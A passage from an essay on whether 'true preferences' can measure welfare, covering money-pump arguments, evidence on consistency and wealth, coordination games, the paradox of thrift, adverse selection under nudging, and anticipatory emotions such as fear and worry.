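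The results on dominance also depended on the display. More than half of the participants broke this rule at least once when they could see what each gamble would pay for each random number. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances, and none of them broke it. The detailed display may have given people a reason to worry about regret, or it may just have made the better gamble harder to spot. Either way, when we ask people to reflect on their choices, we have to decide what to show them, and their considered verdict may depend on that decision.

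### Turning a cycle into a loss

Philosophers and economists have long argued that inconsistent people can be made to lose money, whether or not they accept the rules of consistency. In 1955, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes imagined a university offering a Mr S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the first job to the second and the second to the third, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500. But he prefers the third to the first, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank.

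Suppose Mr S. is about to become an assistant professor. The head of department offers him an associate professorship for $25, and he pays because he prefers it. He pays another $25 to become a full professor. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, so he pays $25 more and is back where he started, $75 poorer. The head of department can repeat this for as long as Mr S. keeps paying, which is why philosophers call it a money pump.

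Because Mr S. could surely see what was happening and stop, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses pumps that work on people who plan ahead. Suppose Mr S. is already a full professor, and the head of department plans to offer him the associate professorship and then, if he refuses, the assistant professorship. Mr S. knows he would accept the second offer, because he prefers that job to his own. Refusing the first offer would therefore make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he expects to accept the first offer. The head of department now proposes to cancel both offers for $25. Mr S. would rather stay a full professor with $25 less than become an associate professor, so he pays, even though he could have kept his job for free by refusing both offers.

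Mr S. could avoid this by deciding to refuse both offers and sticking to his decision, although he would then have to turn down a job he prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do that. The argument also depends on someone who, like his head of department, knows his preferences, controls his options and wants his money. Few of us deal with such a person, although some people do choose in cycles. In an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden that Herweg and colleagues describe, 21 per cent of 100 participants did so with three gambles.

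Joe, the cafeteria customer who will pay a little extra for whatever is at the front, might seem easier to exploit, but he would probably notice what was happening before he had lost a pound. The owner could sell him cake, move the fruit forward, charge him 10p to swap, and then move the cake forward again and charge him to swap back.

Experimenters have run money pumps on people whose choices and prices conflict, like those Lichtenstein studied. Suppose a woman prefers the likely bet but values it at £4 and the unlikely one at £6. A trader can sell her the unlikely bet for £6, swap it for the likely one, and buy that back for £4. She ends up with no bet and £2 less than she started with. Chu and Chu (1990) made trades like this and found that people mostly stopped being inconsistent after a few rounds. Lichtenstein's participants had kept their answers when someone merely explained the inconsistency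 to them. People seem to tolerate an inconsistency that costs them nothing but fix one that keeps costing them money. If so, the revisions people make under a money pump don't show that they were making mistakes before anyone exploited them.

### Looking for the cost

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked beyond thought experiments for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They found little to suggest that breaking rules such as transitivity makes people poorer, less healthy or less happy. This challenges the assumption that inconsistency must be harmful, but the lack of evidence partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study, since few have followed inconsistent people to see how their lives go.

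Consistent beliefs can also be wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Economists whose estimates of the risks obeyed the laws of probability were less accurate than average about the actual risks. This shows that even experts can be coherent and badly informed, but because the survey was about beliefs, it isn't direct evidence on whether consistent preferences are good for people.

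Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, would rather judge a decision method by how well it works where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. A saver might divide her money equally between the funds her pension plan offers. If the plan has one share fund and one bond fund, she puts half her money in shares. With three share funds and one bond fund, she puts in three-quarters. Her exposure to the stock market depends on how someone else drew up the list, which looks like a clear case of context-dependent preference. Yet when DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data, none of the 14 consistently did better. The sophisticated methods need estimates of future risks and returns, and errors in those estimates can wipe out the advantage.

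This is a good defence of her rule, but it works because we can measure success in money. We have no such measure for Joe's habit of taking whatever is at the front. Oliver suggests that adapting to context may have helped our ancestors survive, but even if it did, surviving and having children are not the same as living well.

### Consistency and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman 2014) provides the best evidence that people might lose by being inconsistent. More than 1,000 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide money between two accounts. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out, and the exchange rate between them changed with every choice. If someone picks division X when she could have afforded Y with money to spare, and later picks Y when she could have afforded X with money to spare, no stable ranking explains both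 choices. The researchers scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink for such conflicts to disappear. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and the average was about 0.88.

Among people with similar incomes and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth on average. Most families make many decisions about saving and borrowing over the years, so losses from inconsistent choices could plausibly add up.

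But the wealth could have come first. People with money to manage get more practice at comparing financial options, and people worried about rent may find it harder to concentrate on 25 abstract problems. Being careful, patient or good with numbers could also make people both richer and more consistent. Choi and colleagues adjusted for several differences of this kind, which makes these explanations less likely, but no survey can measure everything that helps people build savings. To establish the cause, researchers would have to make some randomly chosen households more consistent and see whether they were richer than the others years later.

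A high score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who put all her money in the left-hand account every time would be perfectly consistent, however poor the rate. The test also doesn't check independence, the rule Savage broke, since a person can have a stable ranking of the divisions without obeying it. If consistency does make people richer, economists would have a reason to help those who want to be richer avoid conflicting financial choices, but they would still have no reason to tell someone who takes Allais's sure $500,000 that she has chosen badly.

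## What if the result depends on what others do?

The gambles that Savage and the Dutch savers faced paid out by chance, but in much of life the result depends on what other people do. Lecouteux's second objection to the standard concerns these cases, and it combines two points that are easy to confuse. One is that a person who tries to satisfy her preferences may satisfy them less well than if she hadn't tried. The other is that correcting everyone's mistakes at the same time may leave people worse off. The first is about how a person makes decisions and the second is about what a government does to many people at once, so an answer to one may not answer the other.

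### Self-defeating aims

An aim is self-defeating if people achieve it less well because they try to achieve it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examines the theory that each person should aim above all for her own life to go as well as possible. Some people fail at this through incompetence, like a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps ending up in prison. Parfit sets these cases aside because the fault is the thief's, and focuses on people who never do what they believe is worse for them, make no errors, and are still worse off because they are like that.

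Suppose a man's car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward, payable at his house, if she takes him home. He knows that once he is home he will have nothing to gain by paying, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. He blushes whenever he lies, so she can tell, and she drives off without him. If he were the sort of person who keeps promises even at a cost to himself, she would have believed him and taken him home.

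Parfit also describes Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would do so only if she cared much less about writing well, and then the work would bore her. Her case is a problem for people who measure welfare by happiness, but not obviously for a preference standard, because she most wants to write good books and her hard work produces them.

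Parfit denies that cases like the one in the desert refute the theory. The theory gives the man one aim, that his life go well, so it implies that he should become trustworthy if he can and if that would make his life go better. If he could but doesn't, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient gets worse after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

Defenders of true preferences can give a similar reply. Their standard measures how well things have turned out for someone, and doesn't require her to decide by asking at each moment what would satisfy her preferences. The stranded man would rather be at home, having paid the reward, than spend the night in the desert. We think he has done badly for that reason, so we are judging the outcome by his preferences even as we criticise how he pursues them. The reply works well here, but the cases Lecouteux cites are more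 complicated.

### High or Low?

Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms and each choose High or Low. If both choose High, they get £10 each. If both choose Low, they get £1 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Economists call games like this Hi-Lo, and in experiments nearly everyone chooses High. But Gold and Colman (2018) show in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory can't explain why.

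The theory assumes that both players do what is best for themselves given what they expect of each other, and that both know this. Ann does best by choosing High if she expects Ben to choose High, and Low if she expects him to choose Low. The same is true of Ben. So each has a reason to choose High only if the other has one. If they both expected Low, neither could gain by switching alone.

Ann could try treating Ben's choice as a coin toss. High would then be worth £5 to her on average and Low 50p. But Ben can work this out, so he would expect her to choose High and would certainly choose it too, which contradicts her assumption that his choice is random. Caring about each other doesn't help, because they always receive the same amount. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten once added a rule that rational players pick whichever stable outcome is better for everybody. They considered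 this a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

Gold and Colman favour team reasoning. Ann asks what would be best for her and Ben, rather than what she should do given what he will do, and then does her part. If both reason this way, and know that they do, they choose High.

Ordinary game theory gives Ann no reason to choose either High or Low, but it doesn't lead her to choose Low, so Hi-Lo isn't quite a case of self-defeat. In practice, she only has to think there is more than a one in eleven chance that Ben will choose High for it to be the better bet. It is also clear which result best satisfies their preferences. The theory just doesn't explain how to reach it, so the reply protects the standard from this example too.

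However, the example reveals a gap in the definition of true preferences as those a person would act on if she reasoned without error. Two players with SuperReasoner's intellect would know that they prefer £10 to £1, but on the standard theory they still wouldn't know which button to press, so knowing someone's preferences about results isn't enough to identify the choice she would make without error.

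The gap matters more in another game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 9 to each of them. If both chase hares instead, they get 7 each. If only one chases hares, he gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Going after the stag is worth the risk only if a hunter is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will too. Two cautious hunters might settle for 7, although both would prefer 9, and it is hard to say that either has made a mistake. Promising to hunt the stag may not help, since each wants the other to hunt it even if he plans to chase hares himself. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that reason alone requires people to think as a team, and look for a moral argument instead. If they are right, an economist can't treat a failure to think as a team as an error to correct.

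### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

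Most people would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only cause you a day of pain. You can see this now, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something you expect not to do. The contract rules out tricks such as seeing a hypnotist or hiring a hitman to kill you if you back out. Kavka concludes that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, any more than we can believe something just because believing it would benefit us.

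Suppose two people, Fran and Stan, receive the offer. Fran reconsiders her plans whenever the facts change, so she can't form the intention. She stays well and gets nothing. Stan carries out any plan he has made, however pointless it has become, so he can form the intention. He gets the million dollars and spends the next day sick. Both would most like the money without the illness, and both would rather have the money with the illness than neither. Stan therefore does better than Fran by the preferences they share, although he is less reasonable on the day. So the puzzle is not an objection to using those preferences to measure welfare.

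The case is more awkward for anyone who wants to help Stan. Once the money is in the bank, he would be better off not drinking, so a friend who wanted to satisfy his true preferences would take the toxin away. But if Stan had known that his friend would do this, he couldn't have intended to drink it, and he would have lost the million. Correcting people's choices one at a time can remove the benefits of being someone who makes those choices. The friend would have to ask whether drinking the toxin is a good idea and also what happens when everyone knows he will step in.

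### The uses of a bad temper

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to act sensibly can be an advantage. In Parfit's version, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him completely irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by making them and is likely to leave before the police arrive.

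Robert Frank applied the idea to ordinary emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in pay. If Smith thinks Jones will add up the costs and let the matter drop, he may as well take the briefcase. If Jones is known for his temper, Smith will probably leave it alone, and Jones won't have to go to court. Loyalty can be useful in the same way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes an attractive business partner, as long as other people can tell the feeling is genuine.

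Whether Jones's temper saves him money depends on how often it deters thieves. If he let every theft go, four of them would cost him $800. If his temper deters three of the four thieves, he goes to court once and loses $300. Judged by his preference for more money, he is $500 better off with the temper, even though he acted against that preference when he went to court. We again need his preferences to see that his anger was useful.

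But Jones's preferences depend on his mood. When he is calm, he would rather lose a briefcase than a day's pay, and when he is angry, he wants to see Smith in jail. Harsanyi's test would use his calm preferences. If seeing Smith punished is worth $100 to him even when he is calm, going to court didn't go against his preferences, much as Sarah's loyalty explained why she wouldn't bet against her team.

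A defender of the standard might advise people to acquire the dispositions that best serve their preferences. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* objects to Parfit's use of this reply to defend moral theories. If we can fail to achieve an aim by trying to act on it, we can also fail by trying to acquire the dispositions it calls for. The same seems true of personal aims. Jones can't lose his temper by calculating that anger would benefit him, and the stranded man may still blush if he has decided to be honest only to get a lift.

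This limits how useful the standard is as advice, but a good measure can make poor advice. A doctor can measure how well an insomniac slept by counting the hours, even though the patient would be wrong to lie awake trying to sleep for eight. Welfare economists mainly need a measure, so the first of Lecouteux's two points does little to weaken the case for true preferences as a standard of welfare.

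### One person at a time

Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both fish hard, the stock runs down and each earns 1. If only one fishes hard, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each crew therefore earns more by fishing hard, whatever the other does. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It differs from Hi-Lo because good reasoning by each crew leads to a result that both like less than if both had held back.

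Suppose an adviser who cares only about the crews' true preferences finds that both are holding back out of habit. She correctly tells each crew that it would earn more by fishing harder. Both take her advice, and their earnings fall from 3 to 1.

*Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) explains Parfit's view that, of the three theories he compares, only common-sense morality fails in its own terms when it defeats itself. The self-interest theory does not, because it is about what each person has reason to do for herself, and each crew earns more by fishing harder, whatever the other crew does. Common-sense morality is supposed to work for everyone together, so if all parents put their own children first and all their children do worse as a result, the parents have failed at what morality required of them.

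The adviser is in the same position as the parents. She wants to help both crews, but by her own measure she has made both worse off. Governments that try to help people satisfy their true preferences also act for many people at once, so they can't give the answer that the stranded man or Stan could give.

### When everyone saves more

Lecouteux uses the example of retirement saving. Many behavioural economists think that people save too little and would save more if they reasoned better. Lecouteux replies that if everyone saves more at the same time, spending may fall enough to cause an economic crisis. John Maynard Keynes popularized this idea, now called the paradox of thrift, in the 1930s.

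The simplest version assumes an economy with no government and no foreign trade. Everything people earn comes from someone else's spending, either by households on consumption or by firms on investment, such as new machines. Households save whatever they don't consume, so total saving must equal total investment. If investment is fixed at 100 and households save 20 per cent of their income, income must be 100 ÷ 0.20 = 500. If they raise their saving rate to 25 per cent, income must be 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400, and total saving is still 100.

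Income falls in stages. At the new saving rate, households with an income of 500 cut their consumption from 400 to 375. Shops and their staff then earn 25 less, so they cut their consumption by three-quarters of that, or 18.75. Somebody else loses that income and cuts back too. The losses get smaller each time and add up to 100.

If the economy consists of ten identical households, each of them faces these possibilities:

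| | Everyone saves 20% | Only this household saves 25% | Everyone saves 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | About 50 | 40 |
| Consumption | 40 | About 37.5 | 30 |
| Saving | 10 | About 12.5 | 10 |

A household that would give up 2.5 of consumption now for 2.5 more in retirement has a good reason to save more. But when all ten act on that reason, they each lose 10 of consumption and have no more put aside than before. (With only ten households, one household's thrift would noticeably reduce the others' income and some of its own, but with millions it wouldn't.)

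This result depends on investment staying at 100. Normally, when people spend less, the central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper for firms to borrow and invest. If investment rises to 125, income stays at 500 and households do save 125. The extra investment may also make everyone richer later. The paradox is much more plausible in a deep recession, when interest rates are already near zero and firms won't invest because they have too few customers. It also assumes that firms respond to lower demand by producing less rather than cutting prices, and that they can't sell the surplus abroad.

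Automatic enrolment seems to raise saving much less than the jump in enrolment would suggest. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. It compares about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Earlier methods would have put the rise in saving at 2.6 per cent of income. The researchers followed employees for longer and counted the money they lost or withdrew, and found a rise of only 0.6 per cent of income.

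Many employees who had not been automatically enrolled joined later and caught up. At the firms with automatic contribution increases, only 40 per cent of the remaining employees let the first increase go ahead. Others changed jobs before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and employees who left cashed out 42 per cent of their balances. Nine firms is a small sample, but the researchers point to similar leakage from retirement savings in much larger samples.

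In the simple model, raising the saving rate from 20 to 20.6 per cent would cut income from 500 to about 485. Even that would be a bad recession if it happened in one year. But the firms applied these policies only to new employees, so the effect on a whole economy would build up slowly and give the central bank time to respond. Lecouteux also suggests that Americans may save too little because it is collectively rational to do so. Low saving might help the economy in a slump, but this benefit is unlikely to explain why people save so little, since hardly anyone skips a pension contribution to support demand.

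The paradox therefore isn't a strong argument against most pension nudges, but it shows that we can't predict a policy's effect on a population by multiplying its effect on one person.

### The cost of choosing well

In health insurance, careful choices by some people can raise the price for others. Suppose ten employees belong to a plan that pays all their medical bills, and the premium always equals the average cost of covering its members. Four are healthy, four are ill and two are in between. The average bill is $5,000, so everyone pays $5,000. The cover is worth only $2,000 to the healthy employees, but they have never got around to leaving.

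Now a helpful email persuades everyone to review their insurance. The four healthy employees drop their cover and pay their own bills. The remaining six cost an average of $7,000 each, which is more than the cover is worth to the two in the middle, so they drop it too. The four ill employees end up paying $8,000 each.

| Employees | Average bill | What full cover is worth to each | Gain or loss for each |
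|---|---|---|---|
| Four healthy | $2,000 | $2,000 | +$3,000 |
| Two in between | $5,000 | $5,500 | −$500 |
| Four ill | $8,000 | $8,500 | −$3,000 |

The gains of the healthy and the losses of the ill cancel out. The other two lose $500 each, and nobody gains it. Covering each of them would cost $5,000, and each would pay $5,500 to avoid the uncertainty, but they can't get cover at a price that reflects their own costs. Economists call this adverse selection, and in this case inertia was holding it back.

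Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, found something similar using data from a large American firm. The firm changed its health plans and made every employee choose again. In later years, employees stayed in the same plan unless they acted, even though premiums had changed. Handel compared about 1,500 new employees, who had to choose at the new prices, with a similar number of comparable employees who had joined a year earlier and could keep their plan by doing nothing. The new employees were much less likely to take the comprehensive plan after its premium had gone up. According to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

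He then used a model of the employees' health and their attitudes to risk to simulate a nudge that reduced inertia. When he held premiums fixed, people chose better plans and were better off. When he let premiums adjust to reflect who was in each plan, the nudge reduced welfare overall, doubling the loss that adverse selection was already causing. Nobody tried this nudge at the firm, so the result depends on the model. It also matters how much of the $2,032 we regard as a mistake, since some employees may have been willing to pay something to avoid the paperwork.

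The result doesn't hold for all health insurance. In *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021) studied the exchanges where Americans buy their own cover under the Affordable Care Act. They estimate that eliminating inertia would also worsen adverse selection there. But insurers have more power to raise prices when customers rarely switch, and eliminating inertia would reduce that power enough to lower average premiums by 13.2 per cent and raise welfare by $902 per person a year. The benefits would be much smaller if insurers had less market power to begin with, or if there were no risk adjustment to compensate them for covering sicker customers.

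### Firms notice nudges too

Companies may also change what they offer once they know how their customers have been nudged. Spiegler (2014), in *On the Equilibrium Effects of Nudging*, models two firms selling the same product, which costs them nothing to make and is worth 1 to each customer. Each firm chooses a price between 0 and 1 and how to describe it. Customers who can compare the prices buy from the cheaper firm. The others stick with their default, which is either to buy from one of the firms or to buy nothing.

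Let λ be the share of customers who buy by default. In the first version of the model, the firms can quote prices in either of two units, such as monthly or yearly interest, and customers can compare prices only if both firms use the same one. Raising λ gets more people to buy, but it also gives the firms more customers who will pay whatever they charge, so prices go up. The two effects cancel, so customers' total gain (the value of what they buy minus what they pay) is ½ for every value of λ.

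In the second version, one way of describing prices is clear and the other is confusing. The customers' total gain is 1 − λ + λ²/4. When almost nobody buys by default (λ near 0), the firms can win customers only by being easy to compare. They use the clear description and compete on price, and customers gain nearly 1. When everyone buys by default (λ = 1), firms profit from using the confusing description, and customers gain only ¼. Spiegler suggests the model fits insurance policies and magazine subscriptions that renew automatically. He thinks it fits workplace pensions less well, because employers stand between their staff and the investment funds.

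In a third version, people stay with their default because they can't decide between products with different strengths. Customers then gain ½ if they all buy by default and about ⅓ if almost none do, so the nudge helps. To know which version applies, we would have to know why people stick with defaults.

Telling people more can also backfire. Suppose a product has two features, and customers look only at the first. Competition forces firms to put everything into that feature, so the product is lopsided but good value. A regulator then makes the second feature just as visible. If customers can still attend to only one feature, and half now look at each, a firm that is worse on one feature no longer loses all its customers. Competition weakens, and in Spiegler's model average quality falls by half.

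The regulator in this example gives people more information without increasing their attention, which leaves them further from what they want. These models are theoretical and are not evidence about any actual market, but they give us reason not to assume that moving people closer to perfect rationality always helps satisfy their true preferences.

### Preferences about the joint result

A defender can reply that we should measure welfare by people's preferences about the result of the whole policy, not about changing only their own behaviour. The households in the thrift example would rather save more if nobody else changed, but they would also rather live in the economy where everyone saves 20 per cent than in the one where everyone saves 25 per cent. Measured this way, the standard correctly implies that the policy is bad. The same is true of the fishing crews, who both prefer 3 to 1.

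This seems right, and it saves the standard in every case where people agree. But giving people more information isn't enough. Each crew could know exactly what the other would do and still earn more by fishing hard. Economists have to ask about a different set of options, which nobody ever chooses between. A household can choose its own saving rate but not everyone's, so its choices in the bank or at work tell us little about which overall result it prefers, however well we purify them.

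The standard is harder to apply when people's preferences conflict. All ten employees in the insurance example may know exactly what the email will do, but the four healthy ones want it sent and the other six don't. We can respect everyone's true preferences about the joint result and still not know whether to send it.

One option is to approve a policy only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This avoids comparing one person's gains with another's losses, but it would rule out most real policies, since most hurt somebody. It would rule out sending the email and, if someone had already sent it, undoing its effects. Cost-benefit analysts usually instead add up the sums people would pay, which gives a net loss of $1,000 across the ten employees and counts against the email. But that treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. If the healthy employees were poorly paid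 cleaners and the ill ones were well-paid managers, the $3,000 that the inertia had been costing each cleaner might deserve more weight than it gets in that total.

We can't avoid this by going back to Pareto's use of rankings alone. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings into a consistent social ranking can always satisfy a few modest conditions, including that no individual dictates the result. This is true even if each person's own ranking is as consistent as rational choice theory requires. Harsanyi was willing to compare how much different people gain and lose, and to add up the results. Doing so requires more than we could learn by removing errors from one person's reasoning.

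This doesn't count against true preferences in particular, because someone who measures welfare by happiness also has to decide whether a large gain for one person makes up for small losses to several others. A standard of individual welfare can be correct without telling us how to distribute it among people.

Asking people about joint results does, however, raise a problem specific to preferences. Suppose we ask one of the healthy employees which arrangement she would prefer for the whole firm. She understands that the email would save her $3,000, but says she would rather nobody sent it, because she doesn't want her ill colleagues to pay more. This may well be her true preference about the joint result, but it isn't evidence that keeping the old arrangement is better for her. The more we ask people about results for everyone, the more often they will consider other people's welfare as well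 as their own, as the woman who gave up her career for her brother did.

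## Should feelings count when no good reason supports them?

Lecouteux's third objection applies even when other people's actions don't affect the result. Feelings make a person's life go better or worse whether or not she has a good reason for them, so we may misjudge her welfare if we count only what her reasoning favours. Lecouteux takes this argument from the behavioural economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, who built a model of a divided mind.

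### The frightened flier

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, treat behaviour as the result of two interacting systems. The deliberative system assesses options against a person's broad goals, while the affective system consists of emotions and of drives such as hunger. A person can act against her emotions, but this takes willpower, which is harder to summon when she is tired or under stress.

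Suppose Tom has to travel 600 miles to see his sister. When he thinks it over, flying seems better than driving by 10 units, but fear pulls him towards the car with a strength of 6. If resisting each unit of fear takes 1 unit of effort, the total effort is 6, which is less than 10, so he flies. If he is exhausted and resisting each unit takes 2, the total is 12, which is more than 10, so he drives. His goals and his fear are the same in both cases.

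An economist could measure Tom's welfare by his deliberative preferences alone, which favour flying. Lecouteux reports that Loewenstein and O'Donoghue consider this defensible but think welfare also depends on the affective system. They illustrate this with the choice between flying and driving. Tom knows that flying is safer, but he will still be more afraid on the plane than in the car, and a few hours of fear are bad for him even if he is in almost no danger.

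Many people are like Tom. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) notes that even people without phobias often have a powerful fear of plane crashes, which they know to be very unlikely, and little fear of car accidents, which are likelier. It quotes an anxiety researcher who found that patients are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". The paper explains that fear responds to things that don't affect our judgement of a risk, such as how close it is in time. If so, showing Tom the accident statistics again won't help much, because he already believes them.

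Loewenstein and colleagues also distinguish anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones. Anticipated emotions are those a person expects to have later, such as regret if a gamble goes badly. Economists can fit these into their models fairly easily, as one more consequence of the choice. Anticipatory emotions, such as dread and worry, are immediate reactions to a risk, and people have them even if nothing bad happens, so Tom will be afraid on every flight, even those that land safely.

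### Petula's early train

Lecouteux applies the argument to a commuter called Petula, who changes trains on her way to work. The first leg takes 30 minutes, and her second train leaves at 8.40. If she takes the 8.00 train and it is delayed, which happens on 1 per cent of journeys, she will probably miss her connection. If she takes the 7.00, she will almost certainly make the connection, but she usually has a long wait and wishes she had stayed in bed. Petula is a pessimist, so she always takes the 7.00. Norbert, her perfectly rational counterpart, takes the 8.00 and accepts that he will occasionally be late.

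A planner who compared the two might decide that Petula was making a mistake and nudge her onto the later train by selling a single ticket for the 8.00 and its connection. But Lecouteux points out that she might then worry for the whole journey, which is a further disadvantage of taking the later train.

We can work out how much worry it would take to change the answer. Let s be the value of the extra sleep, m the cost of a missed connection and w the cost of the worry, and assume that a delay always makes her miss the connection. The 8.00 is better for her if

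s > 0.01m + w.

Suppose the sleep is worth 10 and a missed connection is worth −300. The risk of missing it then lowers the expected value of each journey by 0.01 × 300 = 3. If Petula doesn't worry, the later train is better by 7. If worry reduces the value by a further 8, the later train is worse by 1. Norbert's choice is right for anyone whose worry reduces the value by less than 7.

Petula might instead take the early train because she wrongly believes that 5 per cent of trains are delayed. At that rate the expected loss would be 15, more than the sleep is worth. This is an ordinary factual error, and if it is her only reason, telling her the true figure will lead her to take the later train and sleep an extra hour. It won't change her choice if she already knows the figure and worries anyway.

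Lecouteux also considers the possibility that pessimism has made Petula dislike risk in general. She might know the odds and feel calm on the train, yet mind missing a connection so much that m is 1,200 for her. The risk would then count as a loss of 12, and the early train would be better. If Norbert is just Petula without her false beliefs, he should share this attitude. If he is Petula without her pessimism, perhaps he shouldn't, but then it is hard to see why his preferences should count as hers. We would need to know how much a rational person ought to dislike risk, and Lecouteux doubts that we can learn this by imagining Petula without errors.

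### What fear makes us do and how it feels

A feeling can influence Petula's choice and also be part of the result. Dread may make her set her alarm for the early train the evening before. If she took the 8.00 instead, she would worry on the journey. An economist can ignore the influence of her dread on the choice and still count the worry as making that journey worse for her.

The feelings a person expects can differ from the feelings she would actually have. Suppose Petula expects worry to make her worse off by 8, but it would really do so by only 2, because she would fall asleep against the window. The later train would then make her worse off by 3 + 2 = 5 but give her sleep worth 10, so she is wrong to avoid it. The England supporters made a similar mistake when they overestimated how unhappy a defeat would make them.

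A smoker may crave a cigarette intensely and get very little pleasure from it. If we measured his welfare by the strength of the craving, we would conclude that smoking was doing him a great deal of good. Counting people's feelings is therefore different from satisfying whatever preferences those feelings produce. The flying example shows that Tom's fear is bad for him, but not that he is better off whenever he acts on it. Lecouteux writes as if the example supported both claims, since he identifies the affective self with its preferences.

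### Preferences over whole outcomes

The objection defeats a standard that counts only deliberative preferences, if those preferences don't account for how the person will feel. Norbert prefers a worry-free journey on the 8.00, which Petula can't have.

This example is a much weaker objection to a standard based on informed preferences, because a fully informed Petula would know that she was going to worry. She would be choosing between being tired and calm on the early train and being rested and anxious on the later one. If the worry makes her worse off by 8, she would prefer the early train, so the standard implies that it is better for her. The standard therefore treats her worry as a real loss, as Lecouteux says welfare analysis should.

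It matters how we imagine the informed Petula. Harsanyi defined true preferences as those a person would have in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, which presumably means a calm one. But a calm Petula choosing a train for herself would pick the 8.00, because she wouldn't worry on it, and that would be bad advice for the real Petula. Railton's version avoids the problem by asking what the calm Petula would want for the anxious one, just as the tourist's well-informed self would want the tourist to have a map.

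Sunstein and Thaler's version is harder to assess because their conditions for true preferences don't determine whether she would still be afraid. SuperReasoner, the error-free cafeteria customer, kept all of Joe's feelings. An economist who treats fear as an error to remove will get a different counterpart, and may recommend a fearless person's choice to someone who is still frightened.

Petula can tell us about her worry, and other passengers can see her checking her watch, so we don't have to invent the worry to make sense of her choices. This matters because adding feelings to the outcomes may seem too easy a way to rescue the standard. We could explain away almost any odd choice like this, much as we could by insisting that cake at the front of the counter is a different thing from cake at the back.

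Sometimes the choosing itself causes the feeling, which is a harder problem. Suppose a woman gives £5 to a charity collector outside a supermarket because she would feel guilty if she refused. She would have preferred not to meet him at all. Her choice shows that giving is better for her than refusing, but not that she is better off when the charity has her £5. If the government took £5 from her in tax and gave it to the charity, she would lose the money without avoiding any guilt, because she would never have had the chance to refuse. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that feelings like guilt, pride and anxiety make it fundamentally difficult for economists to infer welfare from choices. They respond by redefining the bundles of consumption that people choose between.

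### Trouble in Happyville

Petula's worry affects only her journey to work, but governments have to decide what to do about fears that whole towns share and that are expensive to relieve.

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine that they direct environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing the town's high cancer rate. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for an anti-cancer campaign, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still terrified. Portney asks whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1,000,000, zero or something in between.

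The residents would pay for two things, a lower risk of cancer and an end to their fear. Treating the water can't lower their risk, because the water isn't giving anyone cancer. But it might end their fear, and that would be a benefit. If so, treating the water is worth somewhere between zero and $1,000,000.

This case differs from Tom's because the residents have a false belief. If they believed the assessors, they would probably stop being afraid and wouldn't pay anything. An economist who asks only what they would pay if fully informed will therefore put the benefit at zero. That seems wrong, because the director has tried and failed to inform them, and they will go on lying awake. It is better to ask what a resident who knew the facts would want for her frightened self. She might well want the treatment system if it were cheap enough.

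The director could also install a machine that does nothing and announce that it purifies the water. This would cost very little, and if the residents believed the announcement, they would sleep just as well. A preference theorist would find it surprisingly hard to say what they would be missing, since their preference for safe water is already satisfied, although they don't know it. The best answer is probably that they also want officials to tell them the truth. A practical objection is that people who already distrust the government would be even harder to reassure once they found out.

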